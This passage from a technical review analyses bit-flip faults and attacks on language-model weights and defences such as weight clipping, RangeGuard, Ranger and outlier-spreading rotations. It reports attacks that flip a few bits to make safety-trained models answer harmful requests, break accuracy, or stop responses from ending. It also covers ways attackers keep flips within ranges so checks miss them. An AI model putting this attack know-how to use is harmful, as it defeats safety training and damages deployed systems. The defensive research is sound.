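In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, zeroing weights at positions they credit to Yu and colleagues. All five models collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes every time, so the spikes are unlikely to be a quirk of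 one prompt.

Five other models had no published positions to use, so their largest down-projection weights were zeroed instead. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so a lack of large weights does not explain the null result.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their experiment can't establish this, because the team chose the weights differently in the models that collapsed and the models that survived. The surviving models may have super weights that a search by magnitude missed. The result does show that high magnitude alone does not identify a super weight. An informal company test by Wesel (2025), described in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, suggests that super weights may be rarer in mixture-of-experts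 models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The test covered only a few models.

Both super-weight experiments set weights to zero rather than flipping bits, but the arithmetic suggests that a flip could have much the same effect. If a super weight is the largest weight sharing its INT8 scale, the model stores it as 127. Flipping the top bit turns 127 into −1, which makes the weight almost zero.

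In BF16, the top exponent bit is not the only dangerous one. For any weight between 1/128 and 2 in magnitude, flipping one of the next four exponent bits divides the weight by at least 256. This is harmless for most weights but could break the model if it happens to a super weight. A range check would not catch the fault, because a number close to zero is within the permitted range.

### Are large weights the dangerous ones?

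Size is a poor guide to which weights are dangerous. Removing 7,000 of Llama-7B's largest weights did little harm, and the largest weights were equally dispensable in the five models that Subramanian and colleagues searched by magnitude. A few weights have far more influence than the rest, and Cui and Wang (2024) report this imbalance across model families and sizes in *Cherry on Top*. The influence of these weights depends on the values they multiply and where the result goes, as well as on their size.

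For INT8 flips, the claim is right only indirectly, through the shared scale, and flipping a bit in a small weight can break the model. In language models, the evidence that activations matter is much stronger than the evidence that scale does. Liu and Chen report how their three damaging bits rank by activation, but not each weight's quantization scale. None of these studies compared flips in equally active channels with different scales. The case that outlier weights make their neighbours more dangerous in a language model therefore rests on the arithmetic and on the earlier experiments with image classifiers.

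Most outlier weights appear safe to shrink, but a clipping range narrow enough to greatly shrink a super weight could cause the damage that the defence is meant to prevent. When compressing models, Yu and colleagues avoided this by clipping the other outliers and restoring the super weight to its original value.

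## How much does clipping the weights help?

Weight clipping can mean any of three procedures. A developer can keep every weight within a fixed range throughout training, or reduce the largest weights of a finished model once before deploying it. Alternatively, the software can check the weights while the model runs and reset any that have left their permitted range. All three are meant to limit Δw, the change that a flip makes to a weight, and leave the activation x_j unchanged.

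How well a procedure limits Δw depends on the storage format:

| Procedure | INT8 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping during training | Smaller scale, so smaller Δw; the network also learns to rely on more weights | Hardly limits Δw, because a flipped exponent bit can still produce an enormous number |
| Clipping once before deployment | Smaller scale, so smaller Δw | Hardly limits Δw |
| Resetting weights at run time | Limits Δw only if the permitted range is narrower than the range the eight bits can express | Limits Δw to the width of the permitted range |

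### Clipping during training

Clipping during training began as a way to save energy. Lowering a chip's voltage saves power but makes memory errors rise exponentially. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) tried to train image classifiers to tolerate these errors. If a network could tolerate a bit error rate of 1 per cent, the voltage could be lowered enough to cut the memory's energy use by roughly 30 per cent.

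This is a severe test because the bit-flip rate is more than thirty times the one in Liu and Chen's experiments. About one 8-bit weight in thirteen has at least one wrong bit. Ordinary ECC cannot correct all of these errors, because 13.5 per cent of 64-bit words would contain two or more.

Clipping kept every weight between −w_max and w_max throughout training. In one example, a bit flip could cause an error of at most 0.1 in a clipped 4-bit network with w_max = 0.1, compared with 1 in the unclipped 8-bit networks shown beside it. But the errors were larger relative to the weights' narrower range, so the smaller scale alone cannot explain the protection.

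Stutz and colleagues trace the benefit of clipping to how networks are trained. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and training pushes the correct answer's score far above the others. A few large weights can produce most of that gap, but under a tight limit on weight size, the network has to produce it with many moderate weights.

Suppose a score of 10 comes from ten weights of 1.0, each multiplied by an activation of 1. A top-bit flip in one weight changes the score by about 1, or 10%. If the score comes from a hundred weights of 0.1, a flip changes it by about 0.1, or 1%. Random faults will hit the hundred weights ten times as often as the ten, but no single flip can change the score much.

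The main results come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The team combined clipping with careful rounding and with training on randomly flipped bits. This let an 8-bit network use about 20 per cent less energy while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with a normally trained one. A 4-bit network at a bit error rate of 1 per cent used about 30 per cent less energy, and its error rose by less than 2.5 points. In the 2021 follow-up, Stutz and colleagues gave each layer its own clipping limit, which reduced the losses to less than 0.8 points for the 8-bit network and less than 2 points for the 4-bit one. These figures do not isolate the effect of clipping, although the team describes clipping alone as quite effective.

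The follow-up also tested an attacker who chose up to 320 bits to flip. Under this attack, an unprotected network misclassified more than 90 per cent of images, which is no better than guessing. A network trained both with clipping and against this kind of attack misclassified 26.2 per cent. The team was surprised to find that clipping alone was a strong defence against the chosen flips, though training against them improved on it considerably.

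These results may not carry over to language models, which can depend heavily on their super weights. A tight limit during training would force a language model to find another way to do what those weights do, and experiments on image classifiers cannot show whether it could. Developers would also have to train a finished model further to add this protection.

### Clipping once before deployment

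Clipping a finished model takes less compute than training with clipping, and it also lowers the INT8 scale. But without further training, the model does not learn to spread its computation over more weights, so it gains none of the redundancy that Stutz and colleagues observed.

The software has to clip the weights before it chooses the scale. If it keeps the old scale, a top-bit flip still moves a weight by 128 of the old steps, so the clipping does not reduce the error from that flip.

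Clipping the weights once has the weakest evidence in language models. The two teams that tested clipping against bit flips in these models, described below, both reset the weights at run time and left the clean model's weights unchanged. The case for clipping once therefore rests on the arithmetic of the scale.

### Resetting weights while the model runs

Li and colleagues proposed a defence called weight reconstruction in 2020. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as keeping quantised weights within bounds that the software computes from local averages. The defence leaves out biases, which a layer adds to its outputs, and normalisation parameters, which help keep activations at a steady size. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) says Li and colleagues assumed that these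 were too small for Rowhammer to target precisely.

The language-model tests use a simpler and probably looser version. The software records the smallest and largest weight in each layer of the undamaged model, and later resets any weight outside that range to the nearest limit. The results below are weak evidence of how Li and colleagues' original bounds would perform.

Coalson and colleagues tested this check against their own attack, which flips up to 25 bits to make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. The models had float16 weights, and the check ran before each response. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

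| Model | No defence | Clipping | Clipping, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 94.3 | 12.6 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 1.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80.5 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| Average | 87.2 | 9.6 | 70.2 |

Undamaged models answered 9.4 per cent of the requests, so clipping removed almost all of the original attack's effect. The last column is for an attacker who knew about the check and chose only flips that kept each weight within its layer's limits. These flips restored nearly four-fifths of the effect that clipping had removed, and on Qwen2-1.5B clipping made almost no difference against them.

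Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *BitHydra*, even though the attacker did not adapt. Their attack flips one to four bits to stop a model from ending its responses, which wastes computing time. They used INT8 models and cut off every response at 2,048 tokens. The next table gives the percentage of 100 test prompts whose responses reached that limit.

| Model | Bits flipped | No defence | Clipping |
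|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1 | 98 or 100 | 98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 4 | 99 | 79 |

The paper gives two figures for Qwen1.5 without a defence. The lower one is identical to the result with clipping, including the average response length of 2,009 tokens, so clipping may never have changed the damaged weight. Clipping helped DeepSeek-R1 somewhat, but its responses still averaged 1,787 tokens, more than four times their normal length of 384.

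The storage format probably explains much of the difference between the two teams' results. Coalson and colleagues give the example of a float16 weight that changes from −0.1094 to −7,168 when one exponent bit flips. No ordinary layer contains a weight near that size, so even a loose range check detects the error.

In an INT8 model, even a badly damaged weight usually stays within its layer's range. Yan and colleagues describe one scale per layer, set by the layer's largest weight, so the eight bits can hardly represent a number outside that range. If the largest weight is 1.0, the most extreme number available is −1.008. The check would therefore miss the flip from 0.02 to −0.98 in the earlier example.

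The check can still help if a layer's range is lopsided. If the weights run from −0.6 to 1.0, for example, the software would move the damaged weight from −0.98 to −0.6 and remove some of the error. Something like this may have happened in DeepSeek-R1, where the attack needed four flips and the check had more chances to catch one. Yan and colleagues say only that clipping seems to limit certain flips in that model.

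A layer-wide check is even less effective when each output has its own scale, as in the models Liu and Chen tested. If an output's largest weight is 0.3, none of its weights can be stored as a value much beyond 0.3, but the check may allow values up to 1.0.

The comparison is not controlled, because the two attacks have different aims and target different parts of the model, and neither team ran the same attack in both formats. But the adaptive test suggests the same conclusion. Clipping lost most of its benefit when Coalson and colleagues restricted their float16 attack to flips that keep each weight within the layer's range, and INT8 imposes roughly the same restriction on every attack.

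### Flips that stay inside the normal range

The attack in *SBFA* builds this restriction in from the start. It considers a flip only if the damaged weight satisfies

w_min ≤ w + Δw ≤ w_max

where w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights in the undamaged layer. The restriction prevents numerical errors that would crash the model or expose the fault. It also makes every permitted flip invisible to a check on the layer's original range.

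The paper illustrates the rule with a layer whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit of a float16 weight of 0.5 changes it to 32,768, which breaks the rule. Flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5, which is the largest change a single bit flip can make to that weight without breaking the rule.

Restricting the attack to in-range flips hardly hindered it. The experiments tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks, MMLU and SST-2 (classifying sentences as positive or negative). In BF16, a single in-range flip cut accuracy to zero for every model on both benchmarks. Guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU and 50 per cent on SST-2, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

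When the attack could flip bits only in the INT8 weights, one flip pushed accuracy below the guessing level in eleven of the fourteen cases. The other three needed three to seven. INT8 models also keep a few small groups of parameters in floating-point form, and when the attack could also flip bits in those, one flip was enough every time. Each figure is the best of three runs, with accuracy measured on 100 questions. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but sampling error cannot explain a fall from 70 per cent to zero.

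Staying within the range can even help an attacker. In a 32-bit version of Qwen-1.8B, an older gradient-based attack with no range limit hit a numerical error after four flips, when the model still scored 73 per cent on SST-2. With the limit, the same attack continued to thirteen flips and cut accuracy to 1 per cent. But in an INT8 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the limit raised the number of flips the attack needed on MMLU from three to seven.

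In LLaMA-3.1-8B, many of the critical bits were in the down-projection of block 1, the kind of matrix where Yu and colleagues found super weights. Flipping the sign of a super weight could do great harm while keeping it within a symmetric clipping range. But super weights in that matrix cannot be the whole explanation, because a search that excluded the entire matrix still found 18 critical flips.

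### Would a narrower range help?

A check on the original range accepts any value as extreme as the layer's most extreme weight. Clipping the outliers first would narrow that range and leave an attacker fewer flips that pass the check. For example, if the range narrows from ±1 to ±0.2, the largest change an in-range flip can make falls from 2 to 0.4.

Most weights would benefit differently, because a narrower range lets the check catch more flips. Consider a BF16 weight of 0.05. With a range of ±1, the worst flip that passes the check multiplies the weight by 16, to 0.80, a change of 0.75. With a range of ±0.2, the check catches that flip, and the worst one that still passes is the sign flip to −0.05, a change of 0.10.

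The benefit of clipping also depends on what replaces an out-of-range weight. Coalson et al. and Yan et al. used the nearest limit. If a bit flip turns a weight of 0.05 into an enormous positive number, clipping to a range of ±1 would set it to 1, an error of 0.95. Setting it to zero would leave an error of only 0.05. Zero is better for most weights because most are small, but it would be the wrong choice for a super weight.

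A range check on INT8 weights can detect a bit flip only if some integers are invalid. Clipping the weights can make some integers invalid, provided the software keeps the old, wider scale. For example, if a weight of 1.0 originally set the scale and clipping then limits every weight to ±0.2, the valid integers run from −25 to 25. Flipping the top bit changes any of these integers by 128, which puts it far outside the valid range, so the check detects every such flip.

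The wider scale makes rounding coarser because it leaves only 51 integers to represent all the weights. The worst flip that passes the check moves a weight by 16 steps, or about 0.13. If the software chose a new scale and ran no check, a top-bit flip would change a weight by about 0.2. The wider scale and the check are therefore only modestly better than simple rescaling in the worst case. They help more when a top-bit flip occurs in a small weight, because the check would reset that weight to zero.

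Clipping the weights doesn't stop an attacker from searching again. The search in *SBFA* tests a shortlist of 100 candidates, and in the BF16 models between 7 and 62 different flips could each push accuracy below the guessing level. Clipping would have to make all of these flips harmless, along with any others that a new search found. It also wouldn't protect against a sign flip in a moderately sized weight that multiplies a very large activation.

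None of the studies in this section measured the effect of a narrower range on a language model. *SBFA* does not test any defence, and the other two language-model studies kept the original range. The nearest evidence is Stutz and colleagues' test with 320 chosen flips. Their clipping limit also restricted the range that the stored bits could represent, so their attacker was also limited to in-range flips. Their networks held up fairly well, but they were image classifiers trained under the limit and against the attack.

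### RangeGuard: checking each value against its own range

One range for a whole layer is a crude test, because most weights lie far inside it. RangeGuard, the method that Ko and colleagues propose, divides all possible values into several ranges and protects the information about which range each value belongs to. It works inside the memory system and treats weights and activations alike:

1. When a program writes to memory, the memory controller takes a block of 256 bits, enough for sixteen BF16 numbers. It looks up which range each number falls in and gives it the label of that range.
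2. The controller uses an error-correcting code to turn the labels into 16 check bits, which it stores with the data. It then discards the labels. The check bits fit in the space that GPU memory already reserves for ECC.
3. When a program reads the block, the controller works out the labels again from the stored numbers. If a number has moved into a different range, its new label will not agree with the check bits.
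4. The code recovers the correct label, and the controller replaces the damaged number with a typical value from its original range.

Ko and colleagues chose not to correct flips that leave a number in the same range, reasoning that these errors do little harm and that correcting them would waste the limited check bits.

The designers built two versions. For BF16, one sorts numbers into sixteen ranges and can repair any damage within a single 32-bit section of the block. The other uses only four ranges but can repair two sections. Their example of a four-range table is:

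| Magnitude of the original number | Replacement if damaged |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 flipped, RangeGuard would return 0.5 with this table. That is ten times the correct value, but the error is negligible compared with the one the flip would otherwise cause. RangeGuard would not detect a flip from 0.05 to 0.80, because both numbers are below 2.

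A table with finer divisions among small numbers would catch that flip, and the design allows separate tables for weights and activations. It could also detect a super weight that had shrunk almost to zero, which an ordinary range check would miss. Sign flips would still go undetected, because the hardware version sorts numbers only by their exponents.

Ko and colleagues tested RangeGuard with a mixture of single flips, adjacent pairs and bursts affecting up to 32 bits, in proportions taken from a study of memory faults. They ran 100 trials at each bit error rate and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The accuracy of unprotected Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B began to drop sharply at an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰. With RangeGuard, accuracy stayed close to normal up to 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 10⁻⁶ for the 1B model, which are error rates about 1,000 and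 10,000 times higher.

As in the team's tests of single bit positions, most of the faults hit activations. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that limiting extreme values protects a running model, but it provides less evidence about faults in stored weights. In a simulation of an NVIDIA V100 GPU, the extra checking slowed a set of standard programs by an average of 0.008 per cent.

Ko and colleagues did not test RangeGuard against an attacker. RangeGuard uses the check bits that ordinary ECC would use to repair any single flip exactly. This lets it limit much larger bursts of damage, but it doesn't correct a single flip that leaves the value in range. That makes it worse than ordinary ECC against an attack like the one in *SBFA*, which needs only one such flip. The operating system can keep ordinary ECC for chosen regions of memory, and that may be the better choice for stored weights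 if an attacker can flip only one bit in each block.

### Clipping activations instead of weights

A defence can also leave the damaged weight in place and limit the error it causes. Ranger, which Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman published in 2021, records how large each layer's activations become on sample data, then clips any activation that exceeds the recorded limits when the model runs.

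In principle, Ranger covers a weakness of weight clipping. The error in a layer's output is x_j Δw, and Ranger limits the output whether x_j or Δw is large. It should work well against a BF16 exponent flip that produces an output of 10³⁷, since any sensible limit would be far lower. However, two recent tests against deliberate attacks found no benefit.

Coalson and colleagues set Ranger's limits using a fifth of the Alpaca dataset of instructions and responses, and clipped the output of every block. Their attack succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time on average, the same as without the defence. They think this is probably because language models normally produce some very large activations, which set the limits so high that even a badly damaged weight does not push outputs past them.

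In OPT-125M, for example, a single limit for a whole layer would have to allow for the outlier channel's activations of about 6. An error could then make an ordinary channel's activation thirty times larger than normal without triggering clipping. In models with massive activations, the gap between normal values and the limit would be far wider.

Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger on six convolutional networks that classify images or short sound recordings. Their attack damages biases and other small parameters that 8-bit models keep at higher precision. Ranger did not change the attack's success rate on any of the six, because 8-bit arithmetic already restricts each layer's output to a fixed range, and Ranger's limits matched that range in 91 per cent of the activation layers. Flipping a high bit of a bias pushes a whole channel to one end of the range for every input, so the channel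 carries no useful information even though its value stays within Ranger's limits.

The team also tested a stricter version, with separate limits for each channel at every operation. It lowered the attack's success rate on one network, ResNet50, from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent. On the other five networks, the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8 per cent of runs.

Separate limits for each channel might do more for language models, because their outliers stay in the same few channels and the others could have much tighter limits. Abumandour and colleagues did not test Ranger on language models, and Coalson and colleagues did not try separate limits.

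## How does rotation spread outliers out?

A limit on each channel has to allow for the outliers, whereas rotation shrinks the outliers themselves.

### The identity

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if multiplying it by its transpose Qᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. QQᵀ can therefore go between a layer's inputs and its weights without affecting the result:

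Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The software computes QᵀW once, before deployment, and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, it multiplies each input by Q and then by the stored weights. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same output as multiplying the input by W.

An orthogonal matrix also preserves the sum of the squared activations, so it can share out a large value but cannot remove it. Take two channels and the matrix

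Q = (1/√2) × [1, 1; 1, −1]

Rotating the activations (a, 0) by 45 degrees gives (a/√2, a/√2). The peak magnitude falls by 29 per cent, and the squares still add up to a². If the rotation matrix Q mixes all d channels and each of its entries has magnitude 1/√d, the outlier contributes a value of magnitude |a|/√d to each channel.

No rotation can make the largest channel magnitude smaller than an even spread would. The length of a token's activations, |x|, is the square root of the sum of their squares. At least one of the d rotated channels must have a magnitude of |x|/√d or more, because otherwise their squares would sum to less than |x|². The next table applies this bound to the outlier peaks behind the three single points of failure that Liu and Chen verified.

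| Model | Channels | Outlier's peak | Share per channel if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 768 | 7.81 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 9.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 141 | 2.4 |

The actual peaks after rotation would be somewhat larger, because every other channel contributes too. In OPT-125M, the outlier's share is close to the size of an ordinary activation in that layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, spreading the outlier perfectly evenly still leaves a magnitude of 2.4 in every channel.

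The earlier error formula still holds after rotation, with the rotated activation in place of x_j. A flip that changes a stored weight by δ has the same effect as changing every original weight for that output by δ times an entry of Q. With 4,096 channels and a perfectly even Q, each original weight changes by δ/64, some up and some down, so the outlier activation is multiplied by only one sixty-fourth of the flip's change.

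### Rotation also changes the largest weight

The other factor in the damage is Δw, the change in the weight. When the top bit of an INT8 weight flips, Δw is about as large as the largest weight sharing the scale. Rotation spreads out large weights by the same arithmetic that spreads out large activations.

Suppose 4,096 weights feed one output, and one of them is 1.0 while the others have magnitudes near 0.02. This column of weights has length √(1² + 4,095 × 0.02²), or about 1.62. A random rotation keeps the length but points the column in a random direction, so the new weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1.62/√4,096, or about 0.025. The largest of 4,096 such values is usually a little under four times the typical size, or about 0.1. The INT8 scale therefore falls roughly tenfold, and so does the change a top-bit flip can cause.

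The reductions in the largest weight and the largest activation multiply. Suppose that, for one token, the same layer has an activation of 6.4 in one channel and 0.1 in each of the others. Before rotation, the worst top-bit flip changes the output by about 6.4. After a random rotation, the largest activation is about 0.54 and the largest weight about 0.1, so the worst flip changes the output by about 0.05, which is more than a hundred times smaller.

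For random faults, only the smaller scale reduces the average squared error, which in this example falls about a hundredfold.

But rotation can make the scale larger. If all 4,096 weights are 0.02 or −0.02, their largest magnitude is as small as it can be for that many weights with the same sum of squares, and a random rotation raises it to nearly 0.08. If the weights already follow a bell curve, the largest magnitude stays about the same.

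A rotation can also create an outlier if the signs of the weights match those of one of its columns. The Hadamard matrix, the most common rotation that spreads values evenly, has entries that are all 1/√d or −1/√d. In its standard form, one column is entirely positive. If all 4,096 weights were +0.02, this matrix would combine them into a single weight of 1.28 and set the rest to zero. Multiplying the channels by random signs before applying the matrix makes the weights very unlikely to match a column in this way.

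The benefit of rotation for the weights therefore depends on how uneven they were originally. Liu and Chen do not measure this effect separately, so we cannot tell from their results how much of RoR's protection comes from smaller scales and how much from smaller activations. A developer could find out without injecting faults, by comparing each output's scale before and after rotation.

### From compression to defence

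Rotation was first used in language models for compression. An outlier enlarges the scale it shares with neighbouring values, leaving fewer integers to represent them. This badly reduces accuracy in 4-bit and 2-bit formats. Methods that quantise activations as well as weights have this problem in both, because each token's largest activation sets the scale for the rest of that token's activations.

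QuIP (Chee and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the weights by random orthogonal matrices before rounding them. Its theory relies on these rotations being incoherent, meaning that none of their entries is large, so no channel passes mostly into one other channel. QuaRot (2024) uses Hadamard matrices throughout the model, because their entries are all the same size and they are quick to apply. SpinQuant (2025) learns its rotations from sample text. For a layer with 4,096 channels, the learned matrix has nearly 17 million entries.

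*ButterflyQuant* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares how evenly Hadamard and random orthogonal matrices spread outliers. With 4,096 channels, every entry of a Hadamard matrix has magnitude 1/64, or 0.0156, which is the lowest possible maximum. For a random orthogonal matrix, the paper gives a maximum of about 0.054. That figure matches √(log₂ n / n), which is a formula for how the largest entry scales with the number of channels n, not a measurement. The true maximum over all 17 million entries is probably nearer 0.09, and the largest entry affecting any one outlier channel is typically about 0.06. A Hadamard matrix would therefore spread Llama-2-7B's peak of 9.44 into values of about 0.15 in each channel, while a random rotation would leave over 0.5 in the worst one.

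Xu and colleagues argue that a single fixed rotation cannot suit every layer, because outliers take different forms in attention and feed-forward layers. Their method learns a rotation for each layer, and the largest entries of these rotations range from 0.018 to 0.032. Such a rotation may compress a model better, but it could leave twice as much of an outlier in one channel as a Hadamard matrix would. The best rotation for reducing total rounding error in compression may therefore not be the best for defending against faults, where the worst case must be kept low.

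DuQuant, another compression method, comes closest to RoR's starting point. It first identifies the outlier channels and then builds its rotations around them.

### RoR's first version

The version of RoR that Liu and Chen released in March 2026 rotates only the channels it identifies as outliers. It starts by running sample text through the model and recording each channel's peak. For each layer it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these peaks, and flags every channel whose peak exceeds

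τ = max(μ + ασ, 2μ, 1.0)

The standard setting for α is 6. The other two terms stop the rule from flagging channels in a layer where the peaks are all similar or all small.

In a layer like the one in OPT-125M, with 767 channels that peak at 0.2 and one that peaks at 6, the mean and standard deviation of the peaks are both 0.21. This gives a threshold of about 1.5, so the rule flags only the outlier.

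The rule can miss outliers when a layer has many of them, because outliers raise the standard deviation and with it the threshold. By Cantelli's inequality, at most one value in 1 + α² can lie α standard deviations or more above the mean, so with α = 6 the rule can flag at most one channel in 37. If 5 per cent of a layer's channels were equally large and the rest were small, it would flag none of them. Lowering α to 3 raises the limit to one in ten, and some models need that setting.

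For each flagged channel k, RoR builds a Householder reflection. Let e_k be a list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else, and let u be a list with magnitude 1/√d in every position. The reflection is

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), where v = e_k − u

H is strictly a reflection, not a rotation, but it is orthogonal, so the identity holds. It sends e_k to u, so it spreads whatever was in channel k evenly over all the channels.

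The four-input layer from the first section illustrates the whole operation. Its third channel is the outlier, and all entries of u are positive here.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before | 0.2 | −0.1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Activation after | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Weight before | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Weight after | 0.175 | −0.325 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
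| Output error from a top-bit flip, before | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| Output error from a top-bit flip, after | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The output is 0.705 both before and after rotation. Rotation reduces the worst error from 1.8 to 1.0, but a flip in any of the other three weights now causes a far larger error than before, and the largest weight has grown slightly. This trade-off looks unattractive with four channels, but with 4,096, each channel would receive only a sixty-fourth of the outlier.

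In a wide layer, the reflection barely changes the unflagged channels, because v is close to zero everywhere except at position k. With 4,096 channels, each unflagged channel keeps more than 99.9 per cent of its value in its original position. The same holds for the weights, so an outlier weight of 1.0 in an unflagged channel is still about 1.0 afterwards, and the INT8 scale for that output barely changes. The first version of RoR therefore works mainly by shrinking activations, whereas a full Hadamard rotation also spreads outlier weights wherever they are.

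The main exception is an outlier weight in a flagged channel. Super weights are likely to be in this group because they multiply unusually large activations. The reflection would divide a super weight's contribution among thousands of stored weights, so no single flip could remove it. In principle, this also protects a BF16 model from flips that shrink a super weight almost to zero, though not from flips in the top exponent bit.

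A layer with several flagged channels needs several reflections, one after another. The software combines them into

Q = I − VTVᵀ

where V is a d × m matrix, T is an m × m matrix and m is the number of flagged channels. Liu and Chen say that m is typically less than 1 per cent of d, so V and T are small. To rotate the activations, the software computes X − (XV)TVᵀ and never has to build the full matrix Q.

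Each reflection needs a different u, because a reflection that sends e_k to u also sends u to e_k. If two flagged channels shared a u, the first reflection would spread out the first outlier, and the second would gather it into the second channel. Giving each u a different pattern of plus and minus signs avoids this.

### RoR's revised version

In the revised version, Liu and Chen rank the channels by sensitivity instead of only separating outliers from the rest, and they mix some channels more deeply than others. They also replace the chain of reflections with a butterfly structure.

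A butterfly rotation mixes channels in pairs, over several stages. With eight channels, the usual arrangement has three stages. The first pairs channel 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, the second pairs channels two places apart, and the third pairs channels four places apart. Xu and colleagues explain that if every pair mixes evenly, as in the two-channel matrix above, the three stages together make a Hadamard matrix. A layer with 4,096 channels needs twelve stages.

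The table shows the activations at each of these stages. One column starts with 8 in channel 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the other starts with 8 in channels 1 and 2.

| | One outlier | Two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 8 in one channel | 8 in two channels |
| After one stage | 5.7 in two channels | 11.3 in one channel |
| After two stages | 4 in four channels | 8 in two channels |
| After three stages | 2.8 in eight channels | 5.7 in four channels |

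After s stages, a lone outlier is spread across 2ˢ channels and its peak has fallen by a factor of √(2ˢ). An outlier four times as large as its neighbours needs four stages to shrink to their size. One that is thirty times as large, like the outlier in OPT-125M, needs about ten. Deep mixing adds little for a channel that is only slightly too large, which is a reason to vary the depth.

Unlike the first version's reflections, butterfly mixing spreads every channel in a fully mixed group over the whole group, so an outlier weight in any of those channels spreads as well. A weight of 1.0 would contribute only 0.25 to each of the sixteen channels in a four-stage group. The scale should therefore fall for more outputs than in the first version, as long as the original weights were uneven.

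The old integers no longer represent the weights after rotation, so the software must set new INT8 scales and round the weights again. Liu and Chen claim exact equivalence only before this step, and they measure its effect on the finished model by experiment.

### When several outliers add up

Liu and Chen's guarantee covers each original channel's contribution separately. But each rotated channel combines contributions from every original channel, and those from several outliers can have the same sign and add up.

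In the table's two-outlier column, for example, the first stage pairs the outliers with each other and raises the peak from 8 to 11.3, so a defence that stopped there would make the layer more vulnerable. Even after all three stages, the peak is twice as high as it is with a lone outlier. Shallow mixing should therefore pair each outlier with a channel that has small values.

Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, prove bounds on how large the sum can get. They were studying compression to 4 bits, but the quantity they bound is the largest rotated activation that outlier channels can cause, and that is also the multiplier in the damage from a flip. They assume that N channels have constant activations of at most L for every token. After a fixed Hadamard rotation, the outliers' combined contribution to any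 channel is at most

N × L/√d

which is the case where all N contributions have the same sign. If the software first multiplies the channels by random signs, the contributions tend to cancel. With probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now a chosen risk of failure), the largest sum is then at most

L × √(2N(ln 2d + ln 1/δ)/d)

The next table works these out for 4,096 channels and δ = 0.01, as multiples of L.

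| Outlier channels | Bound for any signs | Bound for random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.56 | 0.82 |

The simple bound holds whatever the signs are, so the bound for random signs is tighter only beyond about 27 outliers. With 100 equal outliers and a badly matched fixed rotation, the rotated peak could exceed the original one. With random signs, the peak falls by at least 18 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, and is probably lower still, at around 0.6 times L.

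The software can also try several sets of random signs on sample text and keep the best set. With ten sets, the bound for 100 outliers falls from 0.82 to 0.68. Narita and Sato tested this kind of selection, together with channel scaling, on eight Llama and Mistral models. Without gradient-based training, the compressed models performed about as well as ones prepared with SpinQuant, which uses it.

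For RoR, the number of outliers in a layer therefore matters as well as their size. One per cent of 4,096 channels is about 40. If all 40 were equally large, the best bound would guarantee only that the peak falls by about half, whereas a lone outlier's peak would fall by a factor of 64. Real outliers are rarely equal, and a single dominant channel, as in Qwen2.5-7B, is close to the ideal case for a rotation.

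All of this assumes that the outliers stay in the same channels. Narita and Sato separately treat anything that varies from token to token, and RoR relies on sample text to find the channels worth mixing.

### Why SmoothQuant is different

SmoothQuant (2023) is another compression method that reduces outlier activations without changing a layer's output. Instead of mixing channels, it divides channel j by a number λ and multiplies all the weights in row j by the same number:

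x_j w_j = (x_j/λ)(λ w_j)

SmoothQuant shrinks the activation but enlarges the weights that multiply it. In INT8, a larger weight can raise the scale shared by all the weights that feed the same output. The four-input layer shows how this affects a top-bit flip when SmoothQuant rescales only the third channel.

| λ | Third activation | Third weight | Error from a flip in the first weight | Error from a flip in the third weight |
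|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
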